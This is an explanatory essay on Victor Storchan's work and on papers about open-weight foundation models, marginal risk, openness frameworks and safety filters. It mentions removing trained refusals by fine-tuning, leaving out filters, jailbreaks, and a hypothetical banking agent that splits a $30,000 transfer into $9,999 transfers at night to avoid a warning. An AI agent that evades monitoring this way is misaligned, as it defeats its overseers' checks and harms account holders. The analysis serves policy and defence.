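# Victor Storchan on openness in foundation models and the marginal-risk framework

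## Victor Storchan's career and the dispute over open model weights

Victor Storchan is a machine-learning engineer who has worked at the bank JPMorgan and at Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, and who also writes on AI policy. Since 2024 he has co-authored three papers on openness in AI. The main question in that debate is whether developers should let anyone download a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, alter it and pass it on. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) asked how much danger releasing the weights adds beyond what closed models and older technology already allow, which they called the marginal risk. Storchan is one of the paper's 25 authors. The other two papers, on what "open" should mean in AI and on safety tools for open models, came out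 of meetings held by Mozilla and Columbia University.

Storchan studied mathematics at the École normale supérieure in Lyon and took a master's degree at Stanford's Institute for Computational and Mathematical Engineering, according to an undated biography from the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, a Paris think tank. He was a teaching assistant at Stanford, wrote software at Adobe and worked as a data scientist for the French bank BNP Paribas. The think tank's notice for a November 2020 seminar, *A visa for the European dream* (2020), lists him as a senior machine learning engineer at JPMorgan. He later became a vice president for AI and machine learning there.

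By 2023 he had moved to Mozilla.ai, a company that Mozilla set up to build open AI tools. *Victor STORCHAN*, a speaker page from the French economics conference Les Rencontres Économiques, introduced him as lead engineer there and as scientific director of a series on AI in the journal Le Grand Continent. A February 2025 byline describes him as a former employee of both JPMorgan and Mozilla.ai, where he had become AI research lead. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) still listed him under Mozilla in June 2025, but the paper grew out of a November 2024 meeting, and the affiliation probably dates from then. The think tank's biography, which still places him at JPMorgan, is out of date. He was still writing for Le Grand Continent in June 2026, when it published his *L'intelligence artificielle pose un problème exponentiel à l'humanité* (Storchan, 2026).

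### Earlier work in finance and policy

His research at JPMorgan had nothing to do with releasing models. Banks test trading strategies in simulated markets before they risk money on them. Such a simulator contains software agents of a few known types, and somebody has to decide how many of each type there are and how often they trade. An outsider cannot look that up for a real market, because only the resulting prices and volumes are visible. Storchan, Vyetrenko and Balch (2021), in *Learning who is in the market from time series*, worked backwards from those prices and volumes. They trained two neural networks against each other: one produced fake market data, and the other, the discriminator, learned to tell the fakes from historical data. They then used the discriminator to grade the simulator. For each setting *v* of the agents' parameters they ran the simulator with several random seeds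 *R*, and kept the setting whose output *S* the discriminator *D* rated, on average, most likely to be real:

*v\** = argmax over *v* of E_R[ *D*( *S_R*(*v*) ) ]

Their test market had one market maker, 100 "value" traders, who buy when a stock looks cheap against their own estimate of its worth, and a variable number of "noise" traders, who buy and sell at random. The researchers fixed the number of noise traders and the arrival rate of the value traders, trained the discriminator on data from that market, and then used it to score a grid of alternative settings with 20 runs each. The discriminator picked out the original setting and scored its neighbours above more distant ones. The test used synthetic markets, where the experimenters know the right answer, unlike on a real exchange, where nobody does.

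The policy papers, all for the Groupe d'études géopolitiques, are about resources that Europe, or researchers outside the large technology companies, are short of. The earliest, *A visa for the European dream* (Levy and Storchan, 2020), is about skilled workers. In June 2020 the Trump administration sharply cut new American visas for these workers until the end of the year, and Levy and Storchan saw an opportunity for Europe. They proposed a five-year renewable work visa, valid across the whole European Union, for researchers, engineers and innovative entrepreneurs. Member states would jointly pay for an exemption from income tax in the first two years of the contract. Their main evidence was that immigrant inventors directly contributed to a quarter of US patents between 1976 and 2012.

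A year later, Savage, Sharma and colleagues (2021) argued in *For a Decentralised Global Disinformation Research Cloud* that only companies such as Google, Facebook and Twitter had the data and computing power to study disinformation at scale, and that research had shifted towards those companies' interests as a result. They cited Facebook's decision to cut off researchers at New York University who had exposed its profits from manipulative political advertising. They proposed a network of shared servers, a library of data, and a governance model through which universities, charities, governments and start-ups could use both.

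Before the debate over open weights, Savage and her co-authors described large language models as tools that could speed up hostile influence operations and increase their scale, which is one of the harms that critics of open weights fear. A governance team for the research cloud would approve each institution and individual before they could access the data. Nobody can exercise that kind of control over weights once they are public.

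The third paper, *Financing Infrastructure for a Competitive European AI* (Doan, Levy and Storchan, 2025), is the most ambitious and the least careful with its calculations. Doan, Levy and Storchan compare access to computing power with access to coal in the nineteenth century. They estimate that Europe has about 4% of the world's computing capacity for AI, and they consider a target of 16% by 2030, to match its share of the world economy. That would take 20 gigawatts of electrical power and, they write, €500 to 700 billion. They propose raising the money by redirecting unused EU recovery funds, issuing new European bonds, adjusting the risk rules for banks and insurers, and opening tax-favoured AI funds to ordinary savers.

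Yet the paper also puts the cost of a gigawatt of the newest Nvidia chips at €40 to 50 billion, or €800 billion to €1 trillion for 20 gigawatts. Its lower total is possible only if much of the capacity uses cheaper hardware or prices fall. The web text from the Groupe d'études géopolitiques gives the cost for France alone as €200 to 250 billion in the summary and €250 to 300 billion in the body.

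### What developers release, and what they keep

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other people then adapt to many uses. Examples include Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and Stable Diffusion XL, which makes images. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that training the Llama 2 series took 3.3 million hours on specialised Nvidia chips, which would cost about $6 million at February 2024 cloud prices. Training produces the model's weights, so a person who downloads them can use the model without paying to train it.

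The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Users send requests through a website or a paid interface, and the developer can refuse a request, log it, or close an account. The weights of an open-weight model are widely available. Kapoor and colleagues call this an "open foundation model". Under their definition, the developer need not publish the code or the training data, may attach conditions of use, and may even restrict some users, for instance by age. They admit that a two-way split is crude, but they draw the line at the weights because releasing them ends the developer's exclusive control over what happens to the model.

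"Open source" is a stricter label that also covers the code, information about the training data, and licence terms that let people use and change the system. The term had no settled meaning for AI in early 2024. The Open Source Initiative, which designates software licences as open source, published its definition later that year. Many models that people loosely call open source are only open-weight, so a researcher who wants to check whether a model amplifies biases in its training data may have the weights but not the data needed for comparison. François and colleagues write "open" rather than "open source" to include models whose weights are public while other parts stay private.

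Kapoor and colleagues name five properties that set open-weight models apart from closed ones:

1. More people get access. A developer can limit who may download the weights, but such limits are hard to enforce, as Meta found with its first LLaMA model in March 2023. Lack of skill or of computing power still keeps many people out.
2. Users can customise the model far more. They can fine-tune it (train it further on examples of their own), compress it, or cut parts of it away. Some developers of closed models also offer fine-tuning, though at their own price and within their own limits.
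3. Users can run the model on their own machines. A hospital or a bank can then use it without sending confidential records to anyone.
4. The developer cannot take the model back. It can ask the sites that host the weights to stop distributing them, but the existing copies stay where they are and their owners can share them directly with one another.
5. The developer can barely monitor use. If people run the model through a hosting company, the developer may be able to arrange some checks with that company. When they run it at home it sees nothing.

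People usually argue for open weights because they allow access, customisation and local use, and against them because developers cannot recall the weights or monitor their use. But the same property can bring both benefits and harms, as customisation shows most clearly. A team can fine-tune a model on text in a language the developer neglected and produce one that serves its speakers better than any existing model. Somebody else can use the same procedure, with different examples, to remove the refusals that the developer trained into the model, or to teach an image model to produce sexual pictures of a particular woman. The developer cannot allow the first use and prevent the others, because it no longer controls the file containing the weights. Kapoor and colleagues point out that similar problems arise with closed models wherever a developer lets customers fine-tune them.

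They are cautious about the benefits too. Public weights help outside researchers study how a model works and repeat one another's experiments, which is difficult when companies regularly retire their closed models. Customisation lets more people decide what a model should and should not do, instead of leaving that decision to a single company. However, developers of open-weight models generally do not see the user feedback that helps closed models improve. Open weights may increase competition among companies that build applications, but they are unlikely to make the chip market less concentrated. Storchan and his co-authors found that the economic gains supporters promise are largely undocumented, and asked competition regulators to measure them.

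### The dispute of 2023

By 2023 governments had taken up the dispute. Supporters of open weights argued that wide access would improve research, make AI companies easier to scrutinise, and stop a handful of them from controlling the technology. Opponents argued that it would give malicious people better tools for disinformation, scams, non-consensual sexual images and biological weapons, and that no one could undo a harmful release. A US executive order required the Department of Commerce to report on the benefits and risks of open weights, and EU negotiators partly exempted open models from the AI Act.

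In October 2023, alongside Britain's AI safety summit, Mozilla coordinated an open letter with Columbia University which stated that for AI safety "openness is an antidote not a poison". More than 1,800 people signed it, according to François and colleagues. Surman, Bdeir and colleagues made the case more combatively in *Accelerating Progress Toward Trustworthy AI*, a Mozilla report that names Storchan among its authors and contributors. They wrote that big technology companies were vilifying open approaches to protect their own models and cloud businesses, that criminals can abuse closed models too, and that openness helps to make AI safe.

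Storchan therefore came to the marginal-risk paper from an organisation with a declared position, as did some of his co-authors. They included staff of Meta, Hugging Face, GitHub and EleutherAI, all of which release or host open models or code, as well as academics from Princeton, Stanford, MIT and elsewhere. The paper carries the usual notice that its views are not necessarily those of the authors' employers. These affiliations are a reason to closely examine the passages where the authors call the evidence of danger weak, although they do not make the analysis wrong.

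Nobody outside the group can tell how much of that analysis is Storchan's own. The co-written papers do not record who wrote what, so their claims belong to all of their authors. Kapoor and colleagues note only that their first two authors contributed equally, and Storchan's name appears in a long alphabetical run, so its position does not indicate how much he contributed. The same is true of the 2025 paper on safety tools. In the 2024 Columbia paper on the meaning of openness, he is listed third, ahead of an alphabetical run of names, which suggests that he had a larger part in the work but does not show what he did.

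## How the 2024 paper judges the added risk of open models

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* came out in February 2024 and appeared that year at ICML, a major machine-learning conference. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford led the work. They wanted to explain why researchers who agreed about what a model could do still disagreed about how dangerous it was. An open language model can give accurate information about viruses that cause pandemics, for example, but so can the internet. The model will alarm somebody who compares it with having no information at all, but not somebody who compares it with a web search. Kapoor and colleagues therefore want every analysis to state its baseline, the situation against which it measures marginal risk.

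In a policy brief of December 2023, Bommasani, Kapoor and eight others had already proposed judging open models by their added risk. Storchan did not co-write the brief. The Columbia paper he co-wrote, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), describes the six-step framework as following the brief's recommendation. The steps adapt threat modelling, a method computer-security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how.

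### The six steps, applied to software flaws

The first step is to identify the threat by describing the misuse, how it would work and who would attempt it. The attacker matters because a lone hacker has different methods and resources from a state. Kapoor and colleagues use the example of individuals, small groups or state-sponsored teams automating the search for vulnerabilities, the software mistakes that let attackers in. They note that writing malware is a separate threat that needs its own analysis, although researchers often lump different cyber threats together.

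The next step is to assess the risk that already exists without open models. Attackers have long used fuzzing tools, which feed a program strange inputs until it fails, and free kits such as Metasploit, which can help automate the search for flaws. They also have a natural advantage because they need only one flaw they can exploit, while defenders have to guard against all of them.

The third step covers existing defences. Organisations layer their protections, so an attacker who gets through one layer still has to get through another. They can run the same search tools on their own code and fix what they find. Some also pay bug bounties to outsiders who report flaws.

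The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for vulnerabilities. Sellers on the dark web advertised tools for this purpose, but it was unclear whether the tools ran on open models. Developers of closed models can watch for misuse, but these models were not obviously safer, because a request to find flaws in code may come from an attacker or from the programmer who wrote it. When the researchers gave the same faulty code to ChatGPT, which is closed, and Llama 2, which is open, both identified that it copied data without checking whether the data would fit.

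The fifth step is to ask how easily defenders could improve their defences to deal with the added risk. Google had already used language models to increase the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a fuzzing tool, and, in its malware-scanning service VirusTotal, to explain what suspicious files do. Defenders can also use models to monitor running systems for signs of an attack. Kapoor and colleagues expected defenders to benefit more than attackers from fast, large-scale analysis because they have better access to their own systems.

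Finally, the analyst sets out the uncertainties and assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models for vulnerability detection to be low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and pay for them, and that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

They called this a preliminary analysis of the risk at the time, and their evidence that open models added little risk is thin. A single piece of code cannot establish how open and closed models compare in general. The absence of known attacks is also hard to interpret, because criminals rarely explain their methods and the developer of an open model can barely monitor how people use it.

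### Why sexual images came out differently

Kapoor and colleagues applied the same steps to digitally altered sexual images made without the subject's consent, and found considerable marginal risk. The makers are typically individuals, or groups on platforms such as Reddit and Telegram, and they target people they know as well as public figures. Before open foundation models, people made such images with Photoshop, and by 2020 a Telegram bot using cruder technology had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women. Defences also existed, such as StopNCII, a non-profit that coordinates the removal of known images across platforms.

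The two cases differ mainly in the evidence of marginal risk and the ease of defence. For sexual images there was direct evidence of harm: people had used open models to make vast numbers of them over the previous two years, and the known incidents included fake nude pictures of teenage girls in a Spanish town. Open models also made the abuse easier, because once somebody has fine-tuned a model to depict a particular woman, people with no skill in Photoshop can use it. The developer of a closed image model can enforce safeguards against this, but users of an open one can easily get round them.

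Defence is also harder. A software company can use an open model to find and fix flaws in its own code, but access to an image model doesn't protect a woman from someone who uses it against her. Many image models run on an iPhone or a MacBook, so nobody can realistically stop them from spreading. Kapoor and colleagues thought a crackdown on models tailored to make such images was feasible and justified. They were less sure about new laws, because people can share the images anonymously or through encrypted channels. Even if future models have strong safeguards, people will keep misusing the ones already released.

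The following example, which is not from the paper, illustrates the effect of defences. Suppose scammers send 1,000 emails, filters stop 95% of them, and every email that gets through succeeds. An open model then lets the scammers send 3,000 emails.

| Situation | Emails sent | Share that filters stop | Successful scams | Marginal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No open model | 1,000 | 95% | 50 | (baseline) |
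| Open model, same filters | 3,000 | 95% | 150 | 100 |
| Open model, better filters | 3,000 | 98% | 60 | 10 |

The scammers send three times as many emails in both cases, but better filters cut the marginal risk from 100 scams to 10. An analyst who looked only at the model's capabilities would miss this. The figure of 10 also depends on the baseline. If the filters would have improved to 98% anyway, only 20 scams would have succeeded without the model, and its marginal risk would be 40. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the same subtraction to more realistic attacks, including phishing. It compares a baseline in which nobody gains significantly from using AI with a world in which every attacker makes full use of it.

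### The review of seven earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues also used the six steps to review earlier research. They picked one study for each of seven misuse vectors: personalised scam emails, cyberattacks, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, non-consensual sexual images, and child sexual abuse material. They recorded whether each study addressed each step clearly, partly or not at all. Six of the seven studies were incomplete, and four gave no evidence of marginal risk.

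Some of the studies examined only one part of a crime. In a 2023 study of disinformation, Musser calculated how much propagandists could save on writing but left out the cost of running fake accounts and avoiding moderators, which Kapoor and colleagues thought was likely to be much larger. In a 2023 study of scam emails, Hazell did not analyse whether the emails would get past the protections in email services and operating systems.

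The biosecurity study, by Gopal and colleagues (2023), scored lowest. They clearly identified the threat that people without training could use a model to obtain and create a pandemic pathogen, but did not analyse how someone might attempt this without a model. They mentioned some existing obstacles, such as the small number of researchers able to assemble an influenza virus, but left out others, such as controls on the purchase of raw materials. They did not compare the model's help with what is on the internet, or check whether people could get round the safeguards of closed models. They proposed legal liability and insurance as defences without evidence that they would work, and did not examine their own assumptions, for instance about how models would improve. Kapoor and colleagues cite two January 2024 studies, by RAND and OpenAI, which found that language models did not significantly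 increase access to the information needed for a biological attack compared with the internet.

Only Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023), in their study of child sexual abuse material, dealt clearly with all six steps. They measured a baseline, finding that photorealistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the abuse material on the forums they examined. They described existing laws and how platforms recognise known images. They showed that most of the computer-generated material came from the open Stable Diffusion models, and that people had disabled the watermarking that might have identified it. They explained how more of this material would burden moderators and police, who have to find the real children among the generated ones. They assessed the weaknesses of several possible defences and said what remained uncertain, including the legal status of generated images.

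Kapoor and colleagues stress that an incomplete study is not necessarily flawed. The earlier researchers could not have known about the checklist, and some were not trying to compare open models with anything. But an incomplete study does not, on its own, show that open models increase the risk, nor does a missing comparison show that the risk is low. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), most evaluations still do not measure models systematically against closed models and existing tools.

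### What the framework leaves out

Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework has several limits. Analysts cannot use it to weigh the marginal risk of releasing a model against the benefits, or against what people lose if the developer withholds the model, so the framework alone cannot settle whether to release it. It covers only risks that someone has already identified. It can show where organisations need to cooperate, but it cannot make them do so. To reduce non-consensual sexual images, for example, developers would have to work with social media companies and sites such as CivitAI, where people share image models.

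In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues set aside scenarios in which AI systems take over, which they call speculative. The method would be hard to apply to them in any case. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which also calculates marginal risk, notes that scenarios in which people lose control of AI have no baseline without AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) similarly recommends marginal risk as the usual measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, rather than creates a new one, such as rogue AI.

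### The problem of a rising baseline

In January 2025, Bengio, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) described in the *International AI Safety Report* a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. They also warned of a "boiling frog" scenario, in which many small increases add up to a large one that nobody decided to accept. Suppose that 50 scam emails succeed at first, and each new open model lets ten more succeed. Each release looks harmless compared with the one before, but after twenty releases 250 scams succeed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeated the warning.

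Chen and Alaga (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, distinguish two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline stays fixed, for instance at the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available and so rises with them. They found that AI developers do not consistently say which they use. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, contrast this with established safety practice, which considers how severe and how likely a harm is before and after precautions. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects comparisons between one open-weight release and the next as a "slippery slope".

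A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that a developer can make any increase in risk look small by taking it in smaller steps. One reader replied with an extreme case in which three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone and only a 10% chance of making it safe, and the first to succeed decides the outcome. The chance of disaster is about 89% with three developers and about 86% with two, so the third can say that it adds less than three percentage points.

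This objection applies only partly to the 2024 paper. Its second and third steps use a world without open models as the baseline, so a new open release does not raise that baseline, although new closed models can. But Kapoor and colleagues also allow other baselines and set no limit on total risk.

There are good reasons to keep marginal risk as a measure. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, consider it generally sensible because catastrophes are rare and their absolute risk is hard to estimate. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests that analysts state the increase in absolute numbers, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. Bengio and colleagues want companies or regulators to set a tolerable level of risk first, then compare marginal risk with it. They add that better defences could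 keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

A rising baseline is also sometimes realistic. If criminals can already download a dangerous model, withholding a similar one may change little. Williams and colleagues examined this reasoning in AI companies' policies on competitors' models. It works only if criminals know about the other model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions always hold, and they think the third is unlikely to. A fixed baseline and a ceiling on total risk would answer most of the objection, and analysts could add both to the 2024 framework, although it does not require them.

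### Who has to produce the evidence

Kapoor and colleagues ask governments to fund independent research into the risks of open models. If that research shows significant marginal risk, policymakers can consider further measures, such as strengthening the systems that attackers target. Kapoor and colleagues also want sufficient justification for any rule that heavily burdens open developers. In practice, this leaves the burden of proof with those who want restrictions.

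Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, object to this kind of reasoning in AI policy generally. They argue that governments will systematically neglect some risks if they demand too much evidence before acting. Calls for evidence can also delay regulation and protect an industry, as they did in the debates over tobacco around 1965 and fossil fuels around 1985.

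The objection is stronger for open weights, because a developer can reverse a decision to withhold them but not a decision to release them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that, to avoid catastrophic harm, developers should evaluate the risks before they release the weights. Their tests should account for bad actors' ability to fine-tune the model and remove its protections. *Beyond the binary*, a report by the European think tank CFG, proposes making the degree of openness depend on demonstrated safety, which would move the burden of proof to the developer.

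Restricting models on thin evidence has drawbacks too. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early measures may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary, while waiting may leave society unprepared. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that restrictions could push people towards informal channels and foreign providers, where there is less oversight, unless governments offer a supervised alternative. Restrictions would also hurt countries that lack the hardware to train their own models. But Gomes gives only indirect evidence that people would move to these channels and providers, including the smuggling of restricted chips and a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Neither shows what criminals would do if a developer withheld a model's weights.

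Casper and colleagues want regulation to begin by actively identifying and studying the risks, which is close to the research that Kapoor and colleagues want governments to fund. The two sides differ more on what developers may release in the meantime. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* offers a compromise in which marginal risk determines how much testing a model needs before release. If an open model offers only what people can already get cheaply elsewhere, its added risk is minimal. If it is more capable than the best closed models, its developer should evaluate it most intensively, bring in outside auditors, and keep monitoring it after release.

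## The two Columbia Convenings on openness and safety

The series began with Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, an open letter of October 2023. Its signatories accepted that malicious people can abuse openly available models and that ill-equipped developers can deploy them badly. They said the same is true of proprietary technology, and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". The letter supports these claims only with a general appeal to experience, and its signatories admitted that they disagreed about how developers should release and manage open models. Storchan is the 78th of 1,821 listed signatories. Yann LeCun of Meta and Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral, whose employers released open-weight models, also signed.

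The letter did not explain what "open" means for AI or how openness would make AI safer in practice. Mozilla and Columbia's Institute of Global Politics held a meeting on each question, and a paper followed each meeting.

### A grid for openness

More than 40 people from companies, non-profit laboratories and civil society met on 29 February 2024 to discuss the meaning of openness. Mozilla's *Introducing the Columbia Convening on Openness and AI* (2024) lists Storchan as head of AI research at Mozilla.ai. He and three others reviewed the meeting's technical summary, *Technical Readout* (Marda, 2024). *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* came out in May, with Storchan third among its 16 authors. Its acknowledgements include Stella Biderman and Aviya Skowron of the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, who attended the meeting and gave input on the paper but are not among its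 authors. Both co-wrote the marginal-risk paper with Storchan.

Storchan and his co-authors wanted people to stop judging openness by the weights alone. They drew a grid of the whole AI stack, meaning all the parts of an AI product. At its centre are the three parts of a model:

- Datasets include the text or images for the initial training, the examples for fine-tuning, and the human preferences that teach a model which answers to favour.
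- Code includes the programs that clean the data, train the model and run it.
- Weights include the finished model and also intermediate checkpoints, which are copies saved during training.

The model sits between the infrastructure, such as chips and cloud services, and the product, such as a chat window and the records of what people type. Each part can be more or less open, and the benefits of openness differ by part. Checkpoints let researchers study how a model changes as it learns. Published test questions make scores comparable, because even changes in spacing or punctuation can affect a language model's results.

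Documentation, licensing and safeguards are attributes that apply across the grid. A developer can describe a dataset without releasing it, or put a permissive licence on the code and a restrictive one on the weights. Developers can also add safeguards anywhere, from removing harmful training data to putting a filter on the finished product. In March, Marda still grouped safeguards with code, datasets and weights as things a developer releases. By May they had become an attribute of the whole system, because the information available to a model usually doesn't show how somebody will use its answer.

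The grid's designers deliberately set no requirements for a model to count as open, since people want openness for different reasons. A researcher who wants to reproduce a model needs its data, code and weights, while a hospital that wants to keep its records private may need only the weights and the code to run them. Requirements would also have been hard to agree on. The authors included LeCun, who worked at Meta, and Stefano Maffulli, who ran the Open Source Initiative, which had already declared that Meta's licence for Llama 2 was not open source.

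The paper sorts earlier schemes into gradients, scores and yes-or-no definitions, as the March summary did. Gradients place a system on a scale, such as Irene Solaiman's six levels from fully closed to fully open. Scores add up separate criteria. Researchers at Radboud University used 13, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index has 100. Yes-or-no definitions set conditions that a system either meets or fails. The sorting is untidy because the yes-or-no group includes several model releases that do not define anything and the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, which has three classes.

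The table below fills in part of the grid for three releases. OLMo is a general language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). WildGuard and Meta's Llama Guard 3 are smaller language models that check text for harmful content. The entries for these two follow the list François and colleagues compiled.

| | OLMo (February 2024) | WildGuard | Llama Guard 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | Full training data | Training data | None listed |
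| Code | Training and evaluation code | None listed | None listed |
| Weights | Final models and over 500 checkpoints | Final model | Final model |
| Documentation | Training logs and a paper | Model card and other documents | Model card |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence | Apache 2.0 | Meta's own Llama licence |

People can download the weights of all three, so a definition based on weights alone would class them as equally open. But outsiders could check WildGuard's training data for biases, which they could not do for Llama Guard. With OLMo, they could also study the training process. None of the releases determines the rest of the grid, because whoever deploys a model chooses the chips, the interface and most of the safeguards.

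### The Open Source Initiative's definition and its critics

The Open Source Initiative set a minimum standard for open-source AI in October 2024. Its definition, which InfoQ (2024) summarises, requires developers to release the model's parameters, including its weights, and the complete code for processing the data and training the model. They must also give enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the result. OLMo appears to meet this standard, while Llama Guard 3 fails the data and code requirements. WildGuard would also fail if its developers published no training code.

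The Open Source Initiative's definition does not require developers to release the training data itself. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, report that this has drawn many complaints, and they find a split between open and closed too limiting for systems with so many parts. The Open Source Initiative replies that training data is not equivalent to source code, because people who modify a trained model do not necessarily need it. That is a reasonable answer for modification, but the definition also promises the freedom to study a system, and the organisation itself says that training data is important for that.

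Paris and Rismani (2025), in *When Openness Fails*, object to assessments based only on what a developer has released. They imagine an organisation that hopes to give speakers of a minority dialect more control over their technology. It publishes the weights, code and training data of a language model for the dialect, under a licence that allows every use. The release would satisfy the usual checklists but still fail the speakers. They may not know that they can download and change the model, or may be unable to afford the computing power. If they do adapt it, they may lack the money and staff to maintain it.

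This objection applies to the Open Source Initiative's definition and partly to the Columbia grid. Storchan and his co-authors included infrastructure and warned that expensive chips could keep people from using open models. They also asked which parts matter for which purpose, but left the answer to later work. The grid does not cover who will use a release or what they can do with it.

### Safety beyond the model

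The second Columbia Convening took place in San Francisco on 19 November 2024, with more than 45 participants. A working group had spent six weeks preparing a 40-page background document. Mozilla's *A different take on AI safety* lists Storchan as an "ML Engineer" and gives no employer. The paper marks members of the working group with an asterisk, and Storchan is one of only four of its 20 authors without one, so he probably had less influence on the framing of this meeting than on the paper about openness.

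François and colleagues argue that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model. They cite a March 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Kapoor also co-authored all three papers that Storchan signed. An error that is acceptable in a classroom may be unacceptable in a hospital, even if both use the same model. For instance, speech-to-text tools have inserted invented treatments into patients' medical records, although nobody intended harm. The paper supports its claim with cases like this and surveys of existing tools, but it reports no experiment that measures how much harm system-level safeguards prevent.

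The authors mapped the available tools for five kinds of risk: child safety, harmful content, bias, privacy, and attacks on the model such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick it into breaking its rules. For each risk, they covered five stages of work after the initial training: collecting data, tuning the model, filtering, testing and monitoring. They found large gaps. For bias, they listed datasets and tests but nothing for tuning, filtering or monitoring. For child safety, they found no open benchmark. That gap is hard to close because possessing abuse images is illegal in many countries, so researchers cannot easily share the data they would need to build a detector.

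They also compared 20 content safety filters, which are separate programs or models that check an AI model's inputs or outputs. Some are language models trained to recognise harmful text, some apply rules that a developer writes, and one is an older kind of classifier. Thirteen work only in English, only one handles images, and only two explain their decisions. Filters can also be biased. Early versions of Google's Perspective API, for example, rated comments as more toxic if they contained words such as "Black", "Muslim" or "gay".

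AI agents carry out tasks such as booking travel or moving money, and steps that are harmless individually can add up to a harmful plan. Most filters can also miss this because they judge one message at a time. François and colleagues describe a banking agent that replaces a $30,000 transfer, which would trigger a warning, with three transfers of $9,999 in the middle of the night. They want monitors that examine the whole sequence of actions. But such controls make an agent less useful, for example when it has to stop and ask for approval.

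From these gaps they drew five research priorities:

1. Find out where affected communities can contribute to safety tools.
2. Build filters that cover more languages and media and that developers can adjust.
3. Map the open safety tools and fill the holes.
4. Define the risks of agents and develop safeguards for them.
5. Extend the lists of harms that companies and governments use, which concentrate on a system's direct users and neglect people affected by policing, warfare or pollution from data centres.

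### Adding filters to a chatbot

Suppose a developer wants to build a homework assistant for Spanish-speaking teenagers on an open-weight model. Companies that sell access to closed models usually build in some filtering, but she has to add her own. She first compares models on public safety tests and decides what the assistant should refuse. The safety filters WildGuard and Google's ShieldGemma handle only English, so she chooses the smallest version of Llama Guard 3, which covers eight languages and adds little delay.

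An input filter then checks each question before it reaches the model, and an output filter checks each answer before it reaches the student. Prompt Guard, a much smaller program, can look for jailbreaks, but it processes only 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so she has to split long messages. At night she can run a larger filter over the day's records, since speed no longer matters. François and colleagues suggest the largest ShieldGemma for this, but it would not suit her records, which are in Spanish.

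She also has to decide how strict the filter should be. Suppose students send 10,000 harmless and 100 harmful messages a day. A strict setting blocks 90 of the harmful messages and 200 of the harmless ones, so only 31% of the messages it blocks are harmful. A looser setting blocks 75 harmful and 50 harmless messages, so 60% of the messages it blocks are harmful, but it lets through 25 harmful messages instead of ten. A history student who asks about a massacre will prefer the looser setting, but a parent may not.

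An open filter helps with this choice because the developer can see the probability it assigns to each message and test different cut-off points, whereas some closed services return only a verdict. A supplier also cannot change the filter without her knowledge. She still has to do the testing herself, because there is no standard way to compare filters across languages and types of content.

### Leaving the filters out

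None of this restrains somebody who downloads the same model to write scam emails. The filter is a separate program, so a scammer can simply leave it out. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* describes removing the refusals trained into a model's weights as easy and very cheap, and leaving out a filter takes even less skill. The paper raises the question of how to deal with removable safeguards but does not answer it.

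François and colleagues avoid much of the problem by dealing mainly with unintended harm and with deliberate misuse by people with little skill. They think the debate about openness has focused on malicious people and neglected careless deployment, which causes many of today's most pressing harms. Filters are a sensible response to carelessness. They also stop an unskilled person who misuses somebody else's chatbot, but not one who runs an unfiltered model at home. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that people can now run far more on ordinary computers, and that open models are often less safe than closed ones, partly because many are research products that nobody has prepared for public use.

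The claim that safety depends on the whole system is stronger for defences that the attacker does not control. An email provider can block a scam whether or not the scammer's model had a filter, which is why the six-step framework counts such defences. François and colleagues also quote the US cybersecurity agency's view that open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who often obtain such tools anyway. By the marginal-risk paper's analysis, this is true of software flaws but not of fake sexual images.

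Another approach is to make the weights harder to alter. The map of tools includes one such method, Tampering Attack Resistance, which aims to stop people from removing a model's built-in safeguards. If it worked reliably, it would answer the objection more directly than any filter, but the paper gives no results for it.

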